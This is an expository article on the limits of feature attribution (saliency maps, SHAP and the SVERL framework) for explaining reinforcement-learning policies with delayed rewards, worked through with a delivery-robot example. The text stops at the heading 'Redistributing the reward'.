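# Why feature attribution fails to explain sequential decision policies with delayed consequences

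## Policies, delayed rewards and feature attribution

Feature attribution techniques score each part of a machine-learning model's input by how much it contributed to one output. For a model that rates loan applications, an attribution might give a large negative score to the applicant's debts and a small positive one to her income. Researchers developed the best-known techniques, saliency maps and SHAP, for models that make one prediction at a time, such as the label of an image. Researchers have since applied these techniques to agents that act over many steps, such as game players, drones and traffic-light controllers.

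Whether such an agent's action is good or bad often depends on what happens later. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a warehouse robot crossing an empty stretch of floor. The movement makes sense only to an observer who knows the robot is heading to an empty shelf. A feature attribution explains one output at one moment, but a person overseeing the agent usually wants to know the later goal of the action, which here is to reach the shelf.

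### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent receives a state, a list of features that describes its situation. A feature may be the speed of a car, the charge of a battery or the brightness of one pixel. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run is called a trajectory.

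The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses. It assigns to each state s a probability π(a|s) for every action a; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on a single action. The agent's aim in training is a policy with a high return, the sum of all rewards from a given step onward:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 1, a late reward counts as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a common setting for game-playing agents, a reward that arrives a hundred steps after an immediate one counts about 37 per cent as much.

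Because environments and policies can both involve chance, most of the theory deals with expected returns. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference between value and advantage with Enduro, an Atari racing game. Steering left or right hardly matters on an open road, so every advantage is close to zero even if V is high, but the choice matters a great deal when another car is just ahead.

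A delayed consequence of an action is an effect on rewards at a later step. Most actions in most environments have delayed consequences. In Huber's Pacman example, the player scores only when eating a pellet, but each move towards the pellet helps earn those points.

Delayed consequences shape a policy during training. Q-learning, a standard training method, moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Over many updates, a reward at the end of a trajectory changes the estimates for the steps that led to it. After training, the policy of a typical deep reinforcement learning agent is a fixed function from states to action probabilities, and future rewards are not among its inputs. Feature attribution operates on this function, or on a similar one that estimates V or Q.

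### Gradients and perturbations

Suppose an analyst wants to explain an output f(s), such as the probability of braking. A gradient method scores feature i by the partial derivative ∂f/∂sᵢ at the current state, which measures how fast the output changes as that feature alone changes slightly. This takes little computation for neural networks, because the software that trains them already computes derivatives, and a single backward pass covers every pixel of an image. The scores form a saliency map when they are laid over the image as colours.

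Wang and colleagues drew early maps of this kind for their Enduro agent. Their network computes the state value and the advantages in separate streams, so they could draw a map for each. The value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map showed little while the road was clear and lit up when a car was directly in front. Two outputs of the same network therefore had quite different maps in the same state. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) used the same technique on agents for three Atari games to show which pixels most affected the network's value prediction.

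A derivative describes only the effect of very small changes, which limits its use for explaining policies. Zahavy and colleagues give the example of Seaquest, a submarine game in which a few pixels show whether the player has picked up a diver. Surfacing refills the air supply if a diver is aboard, but otherwise the player loses a life. The best action can therefore change abruptly between nearly identical states, and the derivative on either side of the change can be close to zero. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) also object that a step in the direction of the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, so a high attribution score may belong to a change with no physical meaning.

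In perturbation methods, the analyst makes a larger change to part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Occlusion, the simplest version, slides a grey or black patch across the image and scores each position by how much the output drops while the patch covers it. The patch removes information, but it also adds some. Greydanus and colleagues remark that a grey square might make an image classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant.

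They used a blur for that reason. Their method smooths a small region of the current frame, so that the ball in a game of Pong, for instance, spreads out and its position becomes uncertain. The score for the region centred on pixel (i, j) is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where I is the original input, I′ the input with the blur, and π_u the list of raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for every fifth pixel and enlarged the result to the size of the frame. They computed a second map from the change in the network's estimate of V.

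Because this score is squared, a region that pushed the agent towards an action looks the same on the map as one that pushed it away. The score also pools all the actions, so a bright spot may be unrelated to the action the agent chose. Later methods restrict the score to one action. The method also blurs only the newest frame, although these Atari agents had a memory and could draw on earlier frames.

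LIME, another perturbation method, changes many regions at once. As Huber describes it for images, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar colour. It then makes many copies with random combinations of patches blanked out and runs the model on each. Finally, it fits a simple, usually linear, model that predicts the first model's output based on which patches were present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original picture. The coefficients of the simple model are the attribution.

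### Shapley values

The third family is based on cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953, now called the Shapley value. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, explain it with a parliament of 100 members, where parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A motion needs a simple majority, which takes at least two parties, and any two are enough. If the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party is second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Party C therefore has as much power as the others, despite having only 2 seats.

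In feature attribution the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. The coalition function c(K) is the rule that says what the output would be if only the features in the set K were known. With n features in the full set F, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{K \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[c(K \cup \{i\}) - c(K)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of feature i, the change in output when i is added to the features already known. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in K come before i. The sum is the average marginal contribution of i over all possible orders of revealing the features.

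The formula's appeal is that it is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- **Symmetry:** two features that would add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- **Nullity:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

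*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this result to a wide audience under the name SHAP. The paper showed that LIME and several other techniques all explain a prediction as a baseline plus a sum of feature scores, and that among explanations of this form, only Shapley values meet a closely related set of conditions. LIME's usual settings violate at least one of these conditions. Kernel SHAP, one of the paper's algorithms, is in effect LIME with the weights chosen so that the regression returns Shapley values.

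Calculating the scores exactly takes a lot of computation, since n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Beechey and colleagues treat Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as near the limit of what is feasible. Larger problems need approximation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a neural network to predict the scores for all states at once, which avoids a separate calculation for each state.

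### What it means for a feature to be unknown

A policy takes a complete state as input, so it has no output for a state with a missing feature. The analyst has to choose one, and the Shapley axioms don't determine that choice. Beechey and colleagues show how much the choice matters using the example of a self-driving car and a road sign. The sign at the first junction has two features, a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles), and the car turns right. They imagine two agents that both turn right when the whole sign is visible but act differently when part of it is hidden. Agent A follows the direction if it is visible and otherwise picks a side at random. Agent B turns right if either the direction or the distance is visible.

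| Features known | Probability of turning right, agent A | Probability of turning right, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two features there are only two orders, so each feature's Shapley value is the average of its two marginal contributions. For agent A, the direction adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in either order, so it scores 0.5, while the distance adds nothing and scores 0. For agent B, the direction adds 0.5 when it comes first and 1 − 1 = 0 when it comes second, so it scores 0.25. The distance also scores 0.25. Each agent's scores add up to 0.5, as efficiency requires.

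The two most common rules for handling unknown features can produce exactly these two agents' scores from a single car. Suppose the car follows the arrow and passes two junctions on its route, with signs that read "right, 10" and "left, 2". Under the conditional rule, the analyst averages the policy over the states compatible with the known features. A distance of 10 occurs only with a right arrow, so knowing the distance determines the turn, and the scores are those of agent B. Under the marginal rule, the analyst keeps the known distance and draws the direction from all the states on the route, whatever their distance. Half of the draws are left arrows, so the scores are those of agent A. In those draws, the policy has to respond to "left, 10", a sign that does not exist on the route.

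A third option replaces each unknown feature with one fixed value, such as zero or the average. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the marginal and conditional rules give the same Shapley values when the features are statistically independent and different values otherwise. They write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

Both rules are defensible. Supporters of the marginal rule argue that a feature the model never uses should score zero, and that only their rule guarantees this. Beechey and colleagues, who mostly use the conditional rule, reply that neural networks tend to use every input a little, so the guarantee seldom applies, and that a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. In practice, researchers often use whichever rule their software implements. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the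 conditional rule but then assumed independent features to make the estimates tractable, and the SHAP package computes the marginal version.

For an agent, the analyst must also choose the reference distribution, the set of states from which to draw the unknown values, because it depends on the policy itself. A careful driver, for example, meets different situations from a reckless one on the same road. Beechey and colleagues use the steady-state distribution, which is the share of time an agent spends in each state while following its policy. They point out that one of the first applications of SHAP to an agent's action probabilities did not specify a distribution, which leaves the reader unsure what the action is being compared with.

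### From classifiers to agents

Saliency maps spread from image classification to reinforcement learning because agents that play Atari games process the screen with the same kind of convolutional network that researchers use to classify photographs, so the same code runs on both. The Enduro maps of 2015 followed a method published two years earlier for image classifiers. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists four types of map in use on deep reinforcement learning agents: gradient maps, blur-based maps, object maps and attention maps. Object maps record how the Q-values change when the analyst masks a whole object, and attention maps come from attention layers inside the network.

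SHAP has also been applied to reinforcement learning. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes two early uses on traffic lights, by Rizzo and colleagues in 2019 and Schreiber and colleagues in 2021. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) applied Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, to a drone. Beechey and colleagues count eleven such applications in all. They report that some explain the policy and others the estimated value, and that the papers often did not state the difference.

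The review reports that SHAP values let Schreiber and colleagues see that the traffic-light system was making reasonable decisions. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a list of scores. An engineer can usefully check whether a sensible controller would use the features with high scores. But whether a decision was reasonable also depends on the traffic over the following minutes, which the scores for a single decision do not capture.

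Huber finds that research on explaining single decisions by agents with visual input had mostly applied image-classifier methods directly. A classifier's output can be compared with the correct label immediately, but an agent's action usually has no such label, and the nearest equivalent, the return, is not yet known when the agent acts.

### A delivery robot

All of this can be worked out by hand in a very small example. A delivery robot at a depot observes two features, its charge (low or high) and its parcel (urgent or routine). The four combinations are equally likely. The robot can either go at once or charge first. Its policy is to go at once if the parcel is urgent and to charge first if it is routine. It makes no other decisions, and the consequences follow automatically.

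The reward comes five steps later and is not discounted, so the return equals the reward. Going brings +10 if the charge is high, but −10 if it is low, because the robot is then stranded on the way. Charging first brings +6 in every state, because the parcel arrives safely but late.

A second version of the environment differs only in having a charger on the route. A robot that leaves with a low charge now gets through, and the −10 becomes +10.

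| Charge | Parcel | Action under the policy | Return without a charger on the route | Return with a charger on the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Urgent | Go | +10 | +10 |
| Low | Urgent | Go | −10 | +10 |
| High | Routine | Charge first | +6 | +6 |
| Low | Routine | Charge first | +6 | +6 |

Since the policy is deterministic, the last two columns are also the state values V. The action value Q is always +6 for charging first. For going, Q is +10 with a high charge and either −10 or +10 with a low charge, depending on the version. The parcel determines what the robot does but doesn't affect the value of either action.

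Suppose an overseer at the depot can veto "go" and make the robot charge first. The charge is low, the parcel is urgent, and the robot proposes to go. If the overseer cares about the return, she has good reason to block the action in the first version and none in the second. Her screen shows the proposed action and an attribution with one score for the charge and one for the parcel. It is hard to see how these scores would help her decide whether to use the veto, since the robot has the same four states and the same policy in both versions, which differ only in what happens five steps later.

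## Three things an attribution can explain: the action, the return and the predicted return

The overseer's screen at the depot shows a score for the charge and a score for the parcel, but it doesn't show which output these scores divide up. They could explain the robot's choice to go, the return it will obtain, or an estimate of that return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argued that earlier uses of Shapley values on agents were incorrect or incomplete because they lacked a theory of what the scores meant. Its framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), separates the possible targets. In the extended 2025 version, behaviour attribution explains the action, outcome attribution the return, and prediction attribution the estimate of the return.

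All three attributions use the same Shapley formula and satisfy the same four axioms, differing only in the coalition function. The delivery robot example shows how much this difference matters. As before, the robot has a low charge and an urgent parcel, and there is no charger on the route. The robot's two features are independent, so the conditional and marginal rules give the same scores.

### The action

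In behaviour attribution the output is the action probability π(a|s). When only the features in K are known, Beechey and colleagues use the conditional rule and average this probability over the matching states:

$$c_{\text{behaviour}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_K = s_K\bigr]$$

They choose the average because it is the closest to the original in mean squared error of all policies that use only the features in K. Any remaining difference is due to the missing features.

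The robot goes in two of its four states, so the probability of going is 0.5 when neither feature is known. Knowing that the charge is low leaves it at 0.5, because one of the two low-charge states has an urgent parcel. Knowing that the parcel is urgent raises it to 1, whatever the charge. The parcel therefore scores +0.5 and the charge 0. These scores describe the policy correctly. A charger on the route would not change them, because the policy would be the same.

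When actions are discrete, the output has to be a probability, not the number of the chosen action. Beechey and colleagues point out that some earlier applications averaged action numbers, which makes no sense for a game with separate moves because the average of moves 2 and 3 is 2.5, and there is no move 2.5. Averaging works for continuous actions such as motor torque, for which SVERL attributes the policy's mean action.

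Behaviour is still a common target of attribution. *ReShap* (2026), which distils a trained policy into one that people can read, defines its Shapley values on the policy's output. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) does the same for Atari agents, grouping the Shapley values into clusters and fitting decision trees to the boundaries between them.

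### The return

What an agent knows about its state affects its return only through what it does. Outcome attribution therefore makes the agent act on partial information in the current state and measures the return that follows:

$$c_{\text{outcome}}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr]$$

The policy μ acts as π does, with all features visible, in every state except s. In s, it picks each action with the probability given by the behaviour coalition function for K.

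The robot's true state stays the same throughout, so going always brings −10 and charging first always brings +6. When both features are hidden, the robot goes half the time, and its expected return is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 6 = −2. Revealing the charge doesn't change how it acts, so the return is still −2. Once the parcel's urgency is revealed, the robot always goes, and the return is −10. The parcel therefore scores −8 and the charge scores 0.

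The −8 means that knowing about the parcel lowers the robot's expected return by 8 points compared with tossing a coin. If there were a charger on the route, the expected return would be 8 with neither feature known and 10 with the parcel known, so the parcel's attribution would be +2. Outcome attribution, unlike behaviour attribution, therefore depends on events five steps later.

It may seem odd that the charge scores zero when a low charge is what strands the robot. A simple relation between the two attributions explains the result. If the agent cannot come back to state s, the outcome coalition function is a sum of action values, each weighted by the probability of the action under μ. The linearity axiom then gives

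$$\phi_i^{\text{outcome}} = \sum_a Q(s,a)\,\phi_i^{\text{behaviour}}(a)$$

The parcel has a behaviour score of +0.5 for going and −0.5 for charging first, so its outcome score is 0.5 × (−10) − 0.5 × 6 = −8. A feature can have a non-zero outcome score only if it changes the probabilities of actions that differ in value. The robot's policy ignores the charge, so the charge scores zero however much the outcome depends on it.

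A feature's outcome score can also be negative in a state where the agent acts optimally. In one of the five-square grids that Beechey and colleagues analyse, the best action is east in square 1 and north everywhere else. An agent in square 2 obtains a return of about 6.83 if it knows neither coordinate, 7 if it knows only x, and 6.5 if it knows only y. Squares 1 and 2 have the same y, so knowing y alone makes the agent more likely to go east by mistake. The x coordinate therefore scores about +0.33 and y about −0.17, although an agent that knows both acts optimally.

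The same thing happens in Taxi, a standard test problem in which the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Before the pick-up, the destination has a negative outcome score because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location tends to drive to the wrong place. These scores are easy to misread. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had swapped the scores of the two taxi coordinates in their 2023 paper and then explained the swapped scores using only some of the coalitions that a Shapley value averages over.

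The 2023 paper also defines a global version, which hides features in every state the agent visits. It is meant to answer questions such as which parts of a car's input matter most for its driving overall. For example, road markings may matter a little in many states, while a person in the road may matter a great deal in a few.

### The predicted return

Prediction attribution explains an estimate of the return, written V̂(s). The estimate may come from the agent's own value network or from an outside observer. When some features are unknown, the coalition function averages the estimate over the matching states:

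$$c_{\text{prediction}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(S) \mid S_K = s_K\bigr]$$

Suppose the estimates for the robot are accurate. The values of its four states are +10, −10, +6 and +6, which average 3. The two low-charge states average −2, the two urgent states average 0, and the actual state has a value of −10. The charge changes the estimate by −5 if revealed first and by −10 if revealed second, so its score is the average, −7.5. The parcel changes the estimate by −3 and −8 respectively, so its score is −5.5.

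| | Probability of going | Return obtained | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 0.5 | −2 | 3 |
| Charge known | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Parcel known | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Both known | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| **Score of the charge** | 0 | 0 | −7.5 |
| **Score of the parcel** | +0.5 | −8 | −5.5 |

The charge has the largest prediction score but no influence on what the robot does. An observer who learns that the charge is low should expect a worse result, even though the robot goes whether or not the charge is low.

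### Why SHAP on a value function explains neither behaviour nor performance

Running SHAP on a value network produces the marginal version of a prediction attribution. Beechey and colleagues list three applications of this kind, including the traffic-light study by Schreiber and colleagues. The scores in that study show which features raised or lowered the estimated return, but not why the controller acted as it did.

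The value function V estimates the return of an agent that sees every feature. Hiding a feature from the agent would usually change its actions and hence its return, but the prediction coalition function only averages V over other states, without changing the policy. An attribution of the predicted return therefore doesn't show how much each feature contributes to the return itself, though the two are easy to confuse because V estimates how well the policy performs.

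Beechey and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small grid in which going north is the best action in every square. Each move subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10. The action value of going north is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones, so the average is 8.5 when neither coordinate is known. For an agent in the lower row, learning y reduces the average from 8.5 to 8, whether or not x is already known, so y scores −0.5. Yet the agent would go north and obtain a return of 8 even if it couldn't see y, so y contributes nothing to its behaviour or its performance.

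The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and every state has a value of zero. In the position Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. SHAP on the value function gives all nine squares a score of zero, since no square helps predict a result that is always the same. Outcome attribution gives the highest scores to the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might lose by failing to block.

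Behaviour scores can also mislead someone who reads them as a measure of performance. For the self-driving car's right turn at the first junction, the direction and distance features each have a behaviour score of +0.25 under the conditional rule. A left turn would also reach the destination by a route of the same length, so both outcome scores are zero. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected return there is 9 if the car can read either feature and 4 if it has to guess, and each feature has an outcome score of +2.5.

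In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the same feature has scores of opposite sign. The secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue has positive behaviour and outcome scores because it narrows down the next guess. Its prediction score is negative because the predicted return would have been higher after a clue of zero, which would have identified the code as BB. The negative score doesn't mean that the clue harmed the agent.

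These examples are small and were chosen to make the point. The paper acknowledges that few real problems have a constant policy or a constant value function. However, it also computes outcome and prediction scores for every state of a randomly built grid with 80 states, and the two persistently differ there too.

Prediction scores can sometimes guide action. Beechey and colleagues describe a dice game in which the agent may re-roll either of two dice and wins if the total is at least 10 when the game ends. For a roll of 3 and 6, the 3 scores −0.22 and the 6 scores +0.23. In every state, a die has a negative score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. This works because the agent can change each feature directly. The robot could likewise raise its charge, which scores −7.5, but it cannot make an urgent parcel routine, and the parcel's negative score does not show that.

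Later papers still blur the distinctions. Qian and Zhao describe SVERL as an application of SHAP to value functions, the practice SVERL was designed to correct. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, see this as part of a wider problem. Citing Freiesleben and König, they note that researchers routinely propose explanation methods without defining what they aim to explain, which makes the methods hard to compare.

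### When every score is zero

In the grid where north is always best, outcome attribution gives both coordinates zero in every square. Beechey and colleagues count this as a success because it matches the intuition that neither coordinate matters to performance. But any policy that takes the same action in every state would get the same zeros, even if that action were bad. Averaging such a policy over any group of states still gives that action probability 1, so the modified policy μ is identical to π for every coalition. The return therefore never changes, and all marginal contributions are zero.

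Suppose a delivery robot always goes. With a low charge and no charger on the route, it gets −10, though it could have got +6. Its behaviour and outcome scores are zero for both the charge and the parcel, so an overseer would see only zeros beside an action she ought to block. The prediction scores are −10 for the charge and 0 for the parcel, so they at least identify the low charge as the problem.

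A constant policy is an extreme case, but the first robot's charge gets an attribution of zero for the same reason. Outcome attribution compares the agent with versions of itself that have less information. It doesn't compare the agent's action with a better one, and it can't assign credit or blame to information that the policy should have used but didn't.

Another approach attributes the difference in value between two actions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that SVERL cannot show why an agent prefers one action to another. They compute Shapley values for the difference in Q between the best action and either one alternative or the average of all alternatives. For the robot, going is worth 4 points more than charging first when the charge is high and 16 points less when it is low, an average difference of −6. With the usual averaging over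 the four states, a low charge scores −10 and the parcel 0, so the scores now identify the charge as the feature that makes going the worse choice.

This requires good estimates of Q for both actions. Shi and colleagues study only fully trained policies that always choose the action with the highest Q, on small problems such as Taxi and FrozenLake. Studying only such policies leaves out the situation that matters most to an overseer, in which the agent proposes an action that isn't the best.

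All of these attributions also concern one state at a time. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10 per cent of requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so no single decision needs explaining. The problem is how often the service plays it. They define a behaviour as any number that can be computed from a policy, such as the frequency of that song, and suggest adapting SVERL's outcome attribution to explain that number instead of the return. They have not implemented the idea.

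### The cost of computing the scores

Outcome attribution takes the most computation of the three because it requires estimating the return of a different modified policy for every pair of state and coalition. Behaviour and prediction attribution need only the existing policy or value function to compute their coalition values.

Beechey and Şimşek reduce this computation by training three networks in sequence. The first learns the behaviour coalition function. They train it to predict the policy's action probabilities from states with random sets of features hidden. Partial input doesn't determine these probabilities exactly, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average over the states that match the visible features, which is the coalition value. The second network takes the state being explained and the coalition as extra inputs, so it can estimate the return of every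 modified policy. The third predicts the Shapley values.

They could check the results in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact computation is possible. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all three networks. But the errors accumulated, so a network that learned from another network's approximations was less accurate than one that learned from exact values.

The next experiments applied behaviour attribution to much larger versions of the game, the biggest with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training took about as many updates there as in versions with far fewer states. Nobody can compute the exact scores at this size, and a low training loss shows only that the last network reproduces the approximations it learned from. In the intermediate domains, exact values could be computed only for behaviour and prediction, so the accuracy of outcome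 attribution in large problems is unknown.

Beechey and Şimşek found that they could replace the network for the behaviour coalition function with a single randomly drawn matching state, which halved the training time in the small game and removed one source of error. They also updated the explanation networks while the agent was still learning. The error spiked as the agent improved when they made one or two updates per policy update, but it stayed fairly low with ten or more.

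### Preserving the reward or matching the action

The same disagreement about targets arises for saliency maps. Some techniques train a network to produce a mask that hides as much of the image as possible without changing the agent's action. The parts left visible are the explanation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, call this action matching and argue that a mask should preserve the agent's reward instead, because the agent was trained to obtain reward.

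They give two reasons. First, a car that avoids a collision by moving left by 0.12 could equally have moved by 0.15, so a mask that reproduces the exact number will include details that don't matter. Second, an agent may move right in one game to catch a ball and in another to avoid one, and action matching would give the same explanation for both because the action is the same.

Preserving the reward is harder than matching the action. A neural network computes the action from the image, so action matching can use ordinary gradients, but the reward comes from the environment, which has no usable gradient. Yang and colleagues therefore train the masking network as a reinforcement learning agent. The closer the original agent's reward with the masked image is to its reward with the full image, the higher the masking network's reward. A penalty discourages masks that leave too much visible.

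On Atari games the change made little difference. An agent that saw only the masked image scored 2802 in Enduro with reward matching and 2755 with action matching, and the two were also about equal in Space Invaders. Both did much better than the previous section's perturbation and gradient masks, which scored 1741 and 820 in Enduro.

The two kinds of mask did differ in Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent should keep to the right-hand side of the lane. Action matching highlighted both white edge lines and the yellow centre line, while reward matching highlighted mainly the right-hand white line. To test which was correct, Yang and colleagues removed the lines one at a time. The agent drove about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left line and much worse without the right line. They concluded that attention to the yellow line was redundant, a form of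 overfitting to the exact action.

Yang and colleagues also found that removing the yellow line made the agent's actions harder to reproduce from the masked image, and that adding extra yellow lines made them easier to reproduce. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that the line seems to affect the agent's exact steering but not the return. In SVERL's terms, the line contributes to behaviour but not to outcome, much like the sign at the car's first junction, and each mask can be correct for its own target. Yang and colleagues accept that features found by action matching help people predict what the agent will do.

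They also trained a new agent on roads without a yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the line when it was present. They take this as further proof of redundancy, but it is weaker evidence than the removal test because a network trained without yellow lines may still react to one.

Reward matching also depends on how many steps it covers. The main version compares only the reward of the next step. For the delivery robot that reward is zero whether it goes or charges first, so a mask that hides everything would match it perfectly. Yang and colleagues report that only 1.36 per cent of steps in Pong have a non-zero reward. At most steps, the comparison therefore gives the masking network little to learn from, although they offer their results on such games as evidence that the technique still works. An extended version compares the discounted sum of rewards over K steps. With K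 = 10 in Duckietown, the mask still highlighted the white lines, but further down the road. Explaining the robot's decision to go would require a K large enough to include the reward five steps later.

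## Credit spread over many steps

The delivery robot's reward arrives five steps after its decision at the depot. An attribution at the depot can show which feature affected that decision, but someone investigating a failed delivery also wants to know which step caused the failure. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) calls the first an observation-level explanation and the second a step-level explanation.

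In Pong, a saliency map shows which pixels affected the paddle's movement in one frame. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), instead scored the steps of whole games. In a game the agent won, the high scores fell on the steps where it hit the ball into a corner that the opponent could barely reach. In a game it lost, they fell on the last few steps, where it was out of position and missed. Guo and colleagues argue that explanations of single actions lack this information and so are of little use for finding out why an agent failed.

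Temporal credit assignment is the task of finding which steps were responsible for a result. Researchers developed most methods for it to speed up training, because a learning algorithm must determine which actions to reinforce, but the credit these methods assign to each step can also serve as an explanation.

### Why feature scores do not add up to the return

In behaviour attribution, adding up the feature scores from every step does not explain a whole trajectory. The efficiency axiom requires the scores at each step to add up to the probability of the action in that state minus its average probability over the states the agent visits. When the robot leaves the depot, this sum is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, whether the trip ends in a return of −10 or, with a charger on the route, +10. Adding such sums over a hundred steps gives a total change in probability, which is not a share of any reward.

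Averaging the scores doesn't help either. Beechey and colleagues prove, in Proposition 45 of their 2025 paper, that every feature's average behaviour score is exactly zero if each state counts in proportion to how often the policy visits it. The proof is short under the conditional rule. For any set K of known features, the coalition function is already an average of the action probability over matching states. Averaging it again over all states gives the overall average:

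$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[c_s(K)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_K]\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[\pi(a \mid S)]$$

The right-hand side does not depend on K, so revealing one more feature changes nothing on average, and the Shapley value averages to zero. For example, the parcel's score for the robot going is +0.5 in the two urgent states and −0.5 in the two routine ones. The same result holds for prediction scores. An engineer who averaged a year of signed scores to find the robot's most important feature would get zero for both features. She could average the absolute values, but for behaviour scores the result would still be in units of probability.

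Outcome scores are in units of return, and their average doesn't have to be zero. They also don't add up to the return. In the road-sign example, they add up to 0 at the first junction and 5 at the second, while the car's return is 8. Outcome scores can count the same reward many times. Suppose a route has ten junctions, half of them left turns, and the car earns 10 points only if it takes every turn correctly. If the car couldn't read the sign at one junction, it would have to guess there, and its expected return would fall to 5. The outcome scores therefore add up to 5 at each junction and 50 over the whole route, which is five times the return.

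### Discounting

Feature attributions of V or Q do reflect later rewards, but discounting reduces the weight of distant ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent of its size. A loss of 100 points at that distance lowers V by about 5, the same as an immediate loss of 5 points. A prediction attribution therefore divides only about 5 points among the features for that loss.

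*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) describes discounting as a built-in assumption that actions closer in time to a reward are more relevant to it. Its example is a podcast recommendation that introduces a listener to a show and affects whether she is still a customer months later. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the example of an exam, where studying deserves the credit for a good grade even though turning over the marked paper happens closer to seeing the grade.

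Designers sometimes want discounting, since early rewards may be worth more. But an overseer who cares as much about harm 300 steps from now as about harm now should not rely on a discounted value.

### Advantages

The robot's discount factor is 1, so the only difficulty is timing. When it leaves the depot with a low charge, the loss appears at step five. But the robot makes no decisions after leaving, so the whole 16-point difference from charging first comes from its decision at the depot. A step-level method should therefore assign all the blame to that decision and none to step five.

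The advantage, Q minus V, is the simplest measure of credit for a step. When the parcel is urgent, this robot's advantage for going is zero, because the policy always goes in that state and so V equals the value of going. An agent that always makes the same mistake in a given state therefore gets no blame for it. The mistake shows up only in the advantage of the action not taken, which is +16 for charging first.

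Advantages are more informative for a policy that varies its actions, as most do during training. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the depot. With a low charge, its state value is −2, so going has an advantage of −8 and charging first +8. Li and colleagues describe a method by Pan and Schölkopf (2024) that uses advantages to split an undiscounted return into parts:

$$G_0 = V(s_0) + \sum_t A(s_t, a_t) + \sum_t B_t$$

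Here Bₜ is luck, the amount by which chance events in the environment turned out better or worse than expected at step t. For the coin-tossing robot, the sum is −10 = −2 − 8 + 0, with the −8 at the depot. Unlike the feature scores, these terms add up to the return. This approach assumes that the estimates of V and Q are accurate.

### Redistributing the reward

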